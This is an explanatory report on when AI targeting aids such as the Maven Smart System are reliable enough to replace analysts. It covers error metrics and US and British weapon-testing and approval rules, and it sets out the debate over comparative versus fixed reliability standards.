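# When an AI targeting aid is reliable enough to replace existing systems

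## What a targeting aid does and what "reliable" means

For decades, armed forces have used computers to help choose targets, and in recent years they have added artificial intelligence. A targeting aid is software that detects, identifies, ranks or recommends targets while a person decides whether to strike. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir for the US military. It shows satellite images, radar returns, intercepted messages and other data on one screen, and helps staff decide what to attack and with which weapon. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Between those months, Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the American air campaign against Iran, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's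 AI chief.

The existing system is the people, procedures and older automation that do a job before a new aid takes it over. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that Maven has already replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. Whether an aid is reliable enough to take over depends first on the task, because a strike comes at the end of a long series of separate tasks, and software can do one well and the next badly.

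### One target, from detection to damage assessment

Suppose an enemy missile launcher, mounted on a lorry, is parked in a warehouse yard. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), which follows an account by Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes the steps the US military would take to strike it. A commander first asks for options. An intelligence directorate then searches satellite imagery, intercepted signals and other sources, and builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with a no-strike list of buildings such as schools. At this stage, a person or program has to notice the object in the yard (detection), then work out whether it is a launcher or a fuel tanker, and whose it is (identification).

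An entry in the database is only a candidate target. The Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology* lists the steps that follow as nomination, vetting, validation, listing and prioritisation. An officer nominates the launcher, other staff vet the intelligence behind it, and others validate it by checking whether a strike would be lawful and would serve the commander's aims. Then a weaponeer matches the launcher with an available munition, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. Much of that advice concerns collateral damage, the expected harm to civilians and their property. An interviewee told The Intercept (2026) that staff should corroborate the target with other intelligence and examine it, and the civilians near it, in "as near real time as possible".

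If the commander approves, planners work the launcher into the war plan, operations staff send an air tasking order to a unit, and an aircraft drops the bomb. Analysts then study new images to judge whether the launcher still works. If it does, it goes back on the list.

Launchers also move, so some targets turn up only once a mission is under way. For these, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) prescribe a faster procedure: find, fix, track, target, engage. Allies do not fully agree on when forces must positively identify a target. In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), Italy held that positive identification during the mission is always required only for these targets, at the "fix" step.

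Software can assist at nearly all of these points. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) found aids in use, or close to it, for nominating and ranking targets, choosing munitions, tracking, and assessing damage. Setting a campaign's goals was the only task for which it found AI support to be more aspiration than fact. One of its examples is an Israeli system called Where's Daddy?, which reportedly uses mobile-phone locations to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place. Maven covers most of the chain. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Stanley describes commanders who identify a target, choose the force to attack it, and launch the strike, all by clicking on one screen.

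An error from the Iran campaign shows why it matters which step in the targeting chain an aid performs. On 28 February 2026 a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to the Iranian base next door. A fence went up between them some time between 2013 and 2016, and the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, according to Defense One. On that account, software that located and outlined buildings perfectly would not have helped, because the building was where the database put it, but the database was ten years out of date. Klare says it is unclear whether AI played a part. Some of the software may have given the right warning. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that the target-development platform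 carried alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency".

### Rules, classifiers and language models

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues for avoiding the word "AI" in this debate as far as possible, because an objection to one type of system often doesn't hold for another. That is a fair point, since at least three different kinds of software are used as targeting aids, and they fail in different ways.

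Fixed-rule automation is the oldest kind of targeting aid. Patriot, the US Army's surface-to-air missile system, and Aegis, the Navy's shipboard equivalent, check a radar track's speed, altitude and heading, and whether the aircraft answers an IFF (Identification Friend or Foe) radio query, against criteria that engineers set in advance. Rule-based aids consistently give the same output for a given input (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, 2024), which makes them comparatively easy to check, and after an accident engineers can usually find the rule responsible. But the rules cover only what somebody foresaw, and in 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft.

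Project Maven, which led to today's Maven Smart System, used a different method when it began in 2017. The Pentagon had more drone video than its analysts could watch, so it turned to computer vision, software that learns to recognise objects in images. Developers show the model many images that people have labelled and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels, so nobody has to write a rule for what a launcher looks like. The result is a trained classifier, which gives each new object a label and a score, such as "launcher, 0.87". It can recognise objects whose appearance is too varied for hand-written rules. But it can also fail to recognise a launcher under a tarpaulin for reasons its developers cannot identify, and Blanchard and Bruun count this opacity among the main limits of military AI.

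Large language models came last. These are general-purpose AI models, trained on very large amounts of text and often images, that answer requests in ordinary language. Palantir's Maven system gained one, Anthropic's Claude, in late 2024. Reports differ on what Claude did there. Defense One describes it as a sophisticated interface that helped to coordinate Maven's other models and did not itself recommend targets. According to The Decoder, The Washington Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Both accounts can be true, since the Post was describing Maven as a whole, and Maven could generate targets before it contained any language model. Defense One's account is harder to reconcile with a Wall Street Journal report, quoted in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026), that Central Command used Claude itself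 for "target identification".

Even a model that only summarizes intelligence reports can affect a strike. If it condenses forty reports into one page and omits the one that mentions a school, there will be no wrong label for anyone to notice. A summary has no single correct form, so its errors are harder to count than a classifier's. The model may also misinterpret military terms. Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer who writes for the Modern War Institute, points out that to "destroy" a target, in the military sense, means to stop it from doing its main job for the rest of the mission, and that an off-the-shelf language model may answer as if the word meant physical damage. A newer model, or one given the manual, might well get that example right, but it could still misread another term and fluently answer a slightly different question.

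The language model inside an aid can also change while the aid keeps its name. In *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026), Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, says that the Pentagon dropped Claude after a dispute over Anthropic's safeguards, and that by October 2026 it was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as well as openly downloadable ones. Users who build applications choose among these models. Each model fails in its own characteristic ways, according to Scientific American, so a good test result for Maven with one model is weak evidence about Maven with another.

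### In the loop and on the loop

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from targeting aids by how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a targeting aid causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

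Some systems can operate on either side of that line. Patriot has a manual mode, in which the system picks out a track but doesn't engage it until the operator approves, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages by itself. Manual mode puts the human *in the loop*. Auto-fire mode, with an operator watching and able to stop it, puts the human *on the loop*, which engineers call supervisory control. If the operator is distracted, confused or too slow, the missile still launches in auto-fire mode but not in manual mode.

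Writers do not use the terms consistently. Crifasi wants commanders to remain the final arbiters of lethal force and calls that "human-on-the-loop", though the usual term is "human-in-the-loop". The formal arrangement can also differ from what happens in practice. According to Defense One, Pentagon policy still requires humans to select all targets, and Sankar also denies that AI picks them. But Sankar also said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Sankar has a product to sell, and planning a strike is different from approving it. Still, four hours for 1,000 strikes is about 14 seconds each. An officer who approved targets at that pace would, for most purposes, be on the loop, even if formally in it.

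### Counting the mistakes

Blanchard and Bruun use the definition of reliability from an international technical standard, under which a system is reliable if it functions as intended for a given time in a given environment. Expressing reliability as a number requires deciding which mistakes to count.

An aid that sorts objects into targets and non-targets can make two kinds of error. In a *false alarm* (or false positive), it nominates something that is not a target. In a *miss*, it passes over a real target. *Accuracy* is the share of all objects that the aid sorts correctly, and *precision* is the share of its nominations that are correct. The *base rate* is the share of real targets among everything the aid examines. In the invented example below, two aids each examine 1,000 vehicles.

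| | Launchers among 1,000 vehicles | Found | Missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid A | 100 | 90 | 10 | 50 | 94.0% | 64% |
| Aid B | 100 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 94.0% | 83% |
| Aid A, second area | 10 | 9 | 1 | 55 | 94.4% | 14% |

In the first area both aids make 60 mistakes, so they are equally accurate, but A nominates 50 harmless vehicles and B nominates 10. Accuracy gives false alarms and misses the same weight, although they are not equally bad. A false alarm harms the people in a wrongly nominated lorry, while a miss harms the people a surviving launcher fires at. An aid that never nominated anything would still score 90 per cent here, because 90 per cent of the vehicles are harmless.

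A and B might be the same program. A classifier gives each vehicle a score, and its users decide how high the score must be for the vehicle to go on the list. The program behaves more like A as that threshold falls and more like B as it rises. So a claim about an aid's accuracy is incomplete unless it includes the threshold its users chose.

The last row shows what the base rate does. Aid A has not changed. It still finds nine launchers in ten and still raises a false alarm on one harmless vehicle in eighteen. But launchers are now rare, harmless vehicles supply nearly all the nominations, and precision collapses from 64 to 14 per cent while accuracy goes slightly *up*. The general relation is:

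precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)]

The detection rate is the share of real targets that the aid finds, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it nominates as targets. When real targets are scarce, as they often are among ordinary traffic, even a small false-alarm rate can fill the list of nominations with mistakes. How many of those mistakes lead to a strike depends on the people who check the list.

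Those people look at the scores, so *calibration* matters. An aid is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that of 100 objects with a score of 0.9, about 90 are correctly labelled. Staff can then estimate how many errors a list contains, even if they cannot tell which entries are wrong. Suppose A gives each of its nominations a confidence of 64 per cent. That matches the share that are correct in the first area, but in the second area only 14 per cent are correct and A still shows 64 per cent.

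*Robustness* is the degree to which performance holds up when conditions change. Fog, camouflage, decoys and new types of vehicle can all cause distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which it is used. An enemy has good reason to create such differences, because they can greatly reduce accuracy. According to Pentagon figures cited by Military Times, Maven made correct identifications roughly 60 per cent of the time overall, but less than 30 per cent of the time in conditions such as bad weather.

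All these measures apply to people too. Analysts raise false alarms, miss launchers, overrate their own certainty and do worse in fog. A figure of 94 per cent for a machine is little help in deciding whether it is reliable enough until analysts have been tested on the same vehicles, in the same weather, with the same time to look. Anyone who claims that a targeting aid is reliable enough therefore has to specify the task, the conditions and who it is being compared with.

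## How militaries test and approve weapons and decision aids

Armed forces had procedures for approving equipment long before it included AI. In the United States, a major new weapon normally starts as a written requirement, then goes through tests by engineers and ordinary troops, a safety review and a legal review before units receive it. A targeting aid can miss several of these steps, mostly because of how the Pentagon defines a weapon.

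### The American route

Suppose the US Army wants software to find missile launchers in satellite images, a job that a team of analysts does now. In a large programme, officials traditionally begin with an analysis of alternatives, which compares the possible ways of meeting the need, normally including keeping or improving the existing system. This is the only step at which officials routinely compare the other options with the existing system.

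The Army then writes the requirement. Its most important entries, called key performance parameters, each have a threshold, which is the lowest value the Army will accept, and usually an objective, which is the value it hopes for. In a hypothetical requirement, the software must find 85 per cent of launchers, and ideally 95 per cent, with no more than two false alarms per hundred images. Testers then mostly compare the software with those numbers. If the analysts find 90 per cent, software that finds 87 per cent passes even though it is worse than the people it replaces. If the threshold were 95 per cent, the Army would reject software that found 93 per cent, even though it beat the analysts. A requirement therefore protects against adopting a worse system only if the Army measured the existing one first. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an end to the Pentagon's long-standing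 joint process for validating such requirements, but the services still write them.

Developmental testing comes next. Contractor and government engineers check whether the software meets its specification, usually under controlled conditions. For a classifier, that means running it on labelled images that were not in its training data. The engineers again judge the software against the written requirement, although much of the work at this stage is finding faults while they are still cheap to fix.

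In an operational test, typical military users operate the system under realistic combat conditions. By law, a major weapon programme cannot go beyond limited production until it has completed one. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983 to provide assessments independent of the programmes, then reports on whether the system is effective and suitable for combat. This is a broader question than whether the system met its requirement. The launcher software might meet its 85 per cent requirement and still be of no use because the images arrive an hour late or analysts ignore its alerts. Testers sometimes give the same mission to a unit with the old equipment for comparison, but no general rule requires this. A bad report doesn't automatically stop a programme, since other officials decide whether to buy the system.

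In December 2024, the office issued DoD Manual 5000.101, which covers operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers have to consider how the operators and the software work together and how to keep evaluating a system that changes after its first test, but the manual sets no general pass mark for accuracy.

Even a system with a long test history can fail. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point out in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Patriot had been tested for decades when its batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. A trial with a few hundred targets is also unlikely to reveal an error that occurs once in ten thousand.

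Before release, lawyers review a weapon, and a senior acquisition official decides whether units should get it. Software also needs an "authority to operate", a certificate that it is secure enough for a government network. According to Kane and Chaudhry, one authorisation can take twelve to eighteen months. It covers only whether the program would endanger the network, so an aid that wrongly lists fuel tankers as targets could still pass.

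### How the safety standard grades software

The safety review follows Military Standard 882E, which the Pentagon uses for everything from ejector seats to torpedoes. Engineers list a system's hazards and grade each by probability and by severity, which ranges from negligible to catastrophic (which includes any death). The two grades together give a risk level of low, medium, serious or high. This level mostly determines who has to sign, rather than setting a fixed threshold for approval. A programme manager can accept a low risk, while a high one goes to the service's acquisition chief, who can also accept it.

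Engineers assess software differently because they can rarely estimate how often a given function will fail, and the standard warns against relying on probability for software. They instead grade how much control the software has. That grade and the severity of the possible accident determine how much checking the software needs.

| Control category | What the software does | Checking required if a failure could kill |
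|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware with no time for anyone to intervene | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or shows information on which an operator must act at once | The same |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Gives commands that something else must complete, or supplies critical information for decisions, with several independent safeguards | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing |
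| Influential | Supplies safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid an accident | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
| No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies safety-related information | None specific to safety |

Militaries thus judge software by the amount of work done to check it, without setting an error rate. This approach works best for automation that follows fixed rules. Engineers learn much less from reading the code of a trained classifier or a language model, because what the model has learned is stored in millions or billions of numbers.

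It is also unclear which category a targeting aid belongs in. A programme office could reasonably call the launcher software "influential", since it only supplies information and an officer decides, or "redundant fault tolerant", counting the officer, the intelligence staff and the lawyer as independent safeguards. Either label means less checking than for software that controls the weapon. Both also assume that people would catch the software's mistakes, which is doubtful if they have 14 seconds per target or are all looking at the same wrong label.

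### A comparison test and a fixed limit

The US government has twice in recent decades set an unusually definite standard for a weapon, and neither effort worked out as planned. Congress ordered a direct comparison between an old aircraft and its replacement, and the Pentagon set a numerical limit for cluster munitions.

The A-10 is a slow, heavily armed aircraft that the US Air Force bought in the 1970s to support troops on the ground. The Air Force wanted to retire it and give much of its work to the F-35A, a stealth fighter, but many in Congress doubted that the F-35A could do the job. In the defence act for 2017, Congress barred the Air Force from retiring A-10s until the operational test director had compared the two aircraft in three missions: close air support, combat search and rescue, and directing other aircraft's strikes from the air. Crews flew the trials in 2018 and 2019. Critics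 at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, complained that the trials were too few and too easy to show what the A-10 did best.

The test office did not finish its report until February 2022. When the watchdog group obtained a copy in 2023 under freedom-of-information law, Congress had already let the Air Force begin retiring A-10s. The Pentagon had blacked out much of the comparative data in that copy, so outsiders cannot tell how far either aircraft outperformed the other, or in which conditions.

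Whether the F-35 performed better than the A-10 in a comparison depended largely on the mix of threats chosen. The F-35 can survive air defences that would destroy an A-10, while the A-10 can stay over a battle at low altitude for a long time. A comparison between launcher-finding software and analysts would likewise depend on the images chosen. The software might do better than the analysts on ten thousand clear images but worse on two hundred taken through cloud.

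The Pentagon set a fixed reliability limit for cluster munitions but later dropped the deadline for meeting it. These weapons open in the air and scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs, some of which fail to explode and can kill people years later. In June 2008, Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered that after 2018 US forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their bombs unexploded. Most of the existing stock did not meet that limit, and the Pentagon had not replaced it by November 2017, when Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan removed the deadline. He let commanders keep using the older munitions until there were enough better ones. Newly bought munitions still had to meet the 1 per cent limit or have other safeguards, such as a fuze that deactivates itself.

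The failure rate was also hard to establish. According to the Congressional Research Service, manufacturers claimed rates of 2 to 5 per cent, while people who cleared the bombs afterwards often reported 10 to 30 per cent. Soft ground, trees and age all affect it. When the United States sent cluster shells to Ukraine in 2023, officials cited tests with failure rates no higher than 2.35 per cent, a figure above the old limit.

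The limit did not hold once enforcing it would have left the Army without a weapon it thought it needed. A limit for targeting aids might be easier to enforce, because if the launcher software fails, the analysts can keep doing the job, provided the Army has not already reassigned them.

### Directive 3000.09 and its exemptions

Since 2012 the Pentagon has had a separate policy, Directive 3000.09, for weapons with some ability to act by themselves. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

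Both must go through realistic developmental and operational tests. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that it will finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or seek further input. If the weapon contains AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly with new data. After fielding, the services must test software changes for damage to critical safety features and watch for changes in the design or the surroundings that call for new tests.

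The directive doesn't set a numerical standard for reliability. Its glossary says that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which is not the same as the lowest possible level. One under secretary oversees the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so the policy does foresee a fixed standard. The directive also doesn't require anyone to show that a new weapon is better than the old one. That is a little surprising, because Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the directive, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that weapons are ready when they are "as good as or better than existing weapon systems".

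Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review, in which three top officials must approve them before formal development and three must approve them again before fielding. Among other things, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that the tests were realistic, that trained operators can understand the controls, and that lawyers have finished their own review. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in urgent cases. Some weapons are exempt from it altogether, including supervised weapons that defend a ship or base against sudden or massed attack by engaging materiel targets. The automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot fit best under this exemption, so even some systems that can fire by themselves do not need the review. The public knows little about how the policy works in practice. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s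 plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through the review.

A targeting aid is exempt from the senior review wherever the Army installs it. If the launcher-finding software runs in a rocket battery's fire-control computer, the battery is semi-autonomous as long as a soldier selects the target. The definition of semi-autonomous expressly includes software that identifies possible targets, cues them to the operator and ranks the selected ones. Semi-autonomous weapons need the tests but not the review. If the same software runs in a headquarters, inside something like Maven, it is probably not a weapon system. The directive would then not apply, so it would not require even the tests, although a false alarm could kill the same people.

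The exemption is sensible because the review is for weapons that can attack without further human decision, and a targeting aid leaves that decision to an officer. Horowitz adds that the directive was never what kept humans involved in battlefield decisions, because it governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons. The law of war and separate guidance on the use of force govern the decision to strike, whatever the tool. He also worries less about unreliable drone swarms than about senior commanders who put too much trust in a dashboard such as Maven, software of a kind the directive leaves out.

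The exemption matters most when the software changes. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if engineers alter its algorithms so substantially that it no longer fits its approval. When the Pentagon replaced one company's language model inside Maven with others in 2026, the directive did not require a new review, because it had never required one for Maven.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points to the same gap, since it is unclear where the directive would place AI agents that propose courses of action to a commander. In the Iran war, AI was already automating or advising on steps before and after the firing of a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and argues for treating the whole software-linked chain, from sensor to strike, as a weapon system. That definition would cover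 Maven, but it would also classify a great deal of office software as part of a weapon, and someone would have to decide where the chain begins.

### Britain and the legal review of weapons

Britain's policy has a wider scope than America's. Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, applies to AI throughout the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, so it covers decision aids as well as weapons. The standard in version 1.1, dated 13 November 2024, is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. A related British policy refers to "meaningful human control", achieved through human involvement that suits the context. NATO's principles, revised in July 2024, call for appropriate judgment and care and for clear human responsibility. The British test is no more exact than the American one. An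 official could not use any of these phrases to decide whether 87 per cent was good enough for the launcher software.

The legal review of new weapons applies yet another standard. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons, and Directive 3000.09 repeats that requirement for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

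This standard does not depend on how the older weapon performed, so a weapon that nobody can aim at a particular military target is unlawful even if its predecessor was worse. The standard also sets no minimum accuracy rate. Lawyers ask whether forces can use the weapon lawfully in the circumstances for which they want it, and a weapon that often misses can pass if its users know its limits and stay within them. The launcher software may not be covered at all. It injures no one, so it is hardly a weapon, but it may still be part of a "method of warfare" if it shapes how an army chooses whom to attack. Governments have not settled this, and a state that reads Article 36 narrowly can field a targeting aid without a review under it.

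### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to speed up the use of AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year after that. By early December there was no public report that the Pentagon had issued the update, so the 2023 text remained the latest published version.

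*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that the memorandum replaced a Biden administration national security memorandum whose guardrails the new administration saw as too restrictive. The new memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions", so what counts as reliable depends on whoever writes the requirement. Defence and intelligence officials had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, which would be published only "where appropriate".

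A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth with questions about the update, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire (Gallego, 2026). He listed autonomous weapons and "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems" among the possible causes. There is little in the 2023 directive about preventing friendly fire caused by such recommendations. Gallego also feared that an enemy might trigger a friendly fire incident in a hastily fielded system so that an ally would close its bases to US forces.

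Congress may write some of this into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft 2027 defence act that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft would make the directive's review process a legal requirement and add criteria for testing. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. For a targeting aid, that central record could matter more than anything else in the bill, because a wrong recommendation that an officer catches causes no damage and may otherwise go uncounted.

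Elsewhere, the pressure was to approve weapons faster. In November Hegseth issued a corrected version of a memo on counter-drone weapons. The memo aims to reform approval processes that *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) calls historically lengthy.

### Who tests the language models

The Senate draft would make the operational test director responsible for ensuring that these systems work against adaptive enemies. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the director's staff roughly in half and allowed seven days to carry out the change, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The Pentagon's budget request in 2026 would cut the office's funds by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports.

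In practice, the Responsible AI Office, part of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, has been responsible for testing language models. Kane and Chaudhry write that it began to build clearer test procedures in the spring of 2026, then lost staff to a resignation scheme and a return-to-office order. Much of the remaining evidence comes from benchmarks that vendors supply. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, and the article argues for more testing money. But Kane and Chaudhry do not oppose military AI. They welcome the removal of old barriers and want faster security approvals, but they object that the Pentagon sped up adoption without building the capacity to check what it adopts.

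The timetable makes the shortage worse. Under the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, forces should adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release, and a Barrier Removal Board can waive test requirements that are not set by law. (Kane and Chaudhry attribute a one-month deadline to the June memorandum as well, but its published text only calls for access "without delay".) In May the number of companies approved to supply models for the most highly classified networks rose from one to eight. Thirty days is very little time to design an operational test, find typical users and run it, especially for eight suppliers whose models change every few months. Horowitz, who is far less worried than Kane and Chaudhry about military AI in general, agrees that it is hard to work out how to test a language model for safety-critical uses.

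In the 2026 defence act, Congress authorised a testing sandbox, a team from several offices to evaluate AI, and a committee to decide who is accountable for overseeing it. None of the three existed by August, although their deadlines had passed.

Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to pay for independent testing at universities and federally funded research centres. Testers would compare software with human analysts on classified operational data, and repeat the comparison for every new version of a model. They would also measure how closely operators check the software's output at the pace of a real campaign. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps made such a comparison for Maven's object recognition in 2024, and the analysts did better than the software. The results are still the most recent public figures, and they predate both the Iran campaign and the language models now in Maven.

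## The view that beating the existing system is enough

Under the comparative standard, armed forces may field a system once it performs at least as well as the one it replaces. Analysts outperformed Maven's object recognition in the 18th Airborne Corps' 2024 test, so under this standard the software could not replace them until a later test favoured it.

This standard is attractive mainly because it never rules out an improvement, as a fixed threshold can. If analysts misidentify 8 vehicles in 100 and new software misidentifies 5, setting a maximum of 1 would keep the analysts in place and result in 3 avoidable mistakes per 100 vehicles.

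### Incentives, precision and the tired 18-year-old

Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote Directive 3000.09, gave Schneider several reasons for trusting this standard. The first is that nobody wants weapons to work more than militaries do. An unreliable weapon is a bad weapon, and its operators may die if it fails. Some evidence suggests that care and effectiveness go together. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites research on special operations which found that missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell.

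The incentive is strongest when a failure hurts the user. A rifle that jams endangers the soldier holding it, but if a headquarters puts a family's car on a target list by mistake, nobody at the headquarters is in danger, and the staff may never learn of the error. Horowitz partly concedes this when he says that the training, procedures and incentives that govern troops in the field don't necessarily apply to senior leaders, who are among the intended users of Maven. Crootof doubts that the incentives still work at the Pentagon. She writes that it had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm and eliminated their positions under Hegseth.

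Horowitz's second reason is historical. About 40 militaries have used weapons with a good deal of autonomy since the early 1980s, including missiles that home in on a radar with no human supervision after launch. Such a missile cannot tell whether the radar is on the roof of a school, but Horowitz still thinks these weapons are far better than the area bombing of the Second World War. Schneider guesses that a recent strike on a Hezbollah compound, which he says killed 50 or 100 people, would have killed tens of thousands with the methods of the 1940s, which hardly anyone wants to go back to.

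The third reason is that the human alternative may be less reliable. Schneider compares a drone that outperforms a "sleep-deprived human on their fifth cigarette" to a driverless Waymo taxi that outperforms a human driver. Horowitz accepts the comparison. He does not find the ethical arguments against a system very persuasive if it hits a specific target more reliably than an exhausted 18-year-old and a human is still accountable for its use.

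The analogy is useful because it compares the machine with real drivers, including tired and drunk ones. Soldiers get tired too, and *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight. Ramos served in that platoon and still argues for human judgment over autonomous weapons, so one can accept everything Horowitz says about exhaustion and reject his conclusion.

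But cars are much easier to compare than targeting aids. Police and insurers record crashes, and engineers can divide them by the miles driven. Many wrong strikes go unrecorded, which is one reason there is so little field data. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Project Maven had reduced harm in Somalia. An enemy will also disguise a launcher to fool a targeting aid, whereas other drivers don't disguise their cars to fool a Waymo.

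Horowitz does not think every new system passes his test. He agrees with Anthropic that large language models are not ready for autonomous weapons, and he doubts that a weapon that relied on one would pass the Pentagon's review. He wants people to distinguish the objection that a machine should not do the job from the objection that it cannot yet do it well.

### How machines might spare civilians

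The roboticist Ronald Arkin went further in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), arguing that robots could eventually behave better in battle than soldiers do. He cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, published in 2006, in which about 10 per cent reported mistreating civilians, for example by kicking them or needlessly destroying their property, and 17 per cent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Arkin argued that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. He also argued that it can operate without fear or anger and combine information from more sensors than a person could follow.

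Most of this supports armed robots better than targeting aids. An analyst at a desk is not firing in self-defence, and an analyst's worst errors probably come from poor images and old data more often than from rage. Arkin's points about combining information and "scenario fulfilment" do apply to targeting aids. Scenario fulfilment is the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. He thinks it contributed to the USS Vincennes disaster of 1988, when an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Crootof blames the same disaster mainly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. She says the ship's Aegis system labelled the airliner as a fighter, and the crew believed the label despite data that contradicted it. Both explanations may be right, but the existing system in 1988 was already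 a crew with a computer, so the case is weak evidence about how people perform without one.

Arkin later argued, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, that if robots came to obey the law of war better than soldiers, without performing worse on the mission, using them might be a moral imperative. He expected this "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow situations, with the robots working alongside soldiers. Although his baseline was outperforming humans, he also wanted something like a fixed standard met first, since he supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards.

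Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski work at CNA, a research organisation that has analysed about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm for the US military and others. Their case is more useful for judging targeting aids because it starts from how civilians die. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), they report that the US military had assumed that most civilian casualties in Afghanistan were bystanders near a real target, but that in about half of the incidents, forces had mistaken the civilians themselves for the target. A more precise weapon does not prevent that mistake, which weakens Horowitz's argument from precision. But an aid that identified targets better could prevent a great deal of harm.

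Lewis and Ilachinski propose several such aids:

- One would warn a drone operator, who often zooms in just before firing, that someone has walked into the area.
- Another would compare the images behind a damage estimate with newer ones and point out changes, such as extra cars beside a building.
- A third would notice that the vehicle under surveillance was no longer the one that the drone had first followed.
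- The last would look for a red cross or red crescent that the crew had missed.

Something similar might have helped at Minab, where the database still showed a school as part of a military base. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts hope automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps will flag such errors. RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) extends the argument to foundation models, such as large language models, and suggests that they could fill gaps in human attention.

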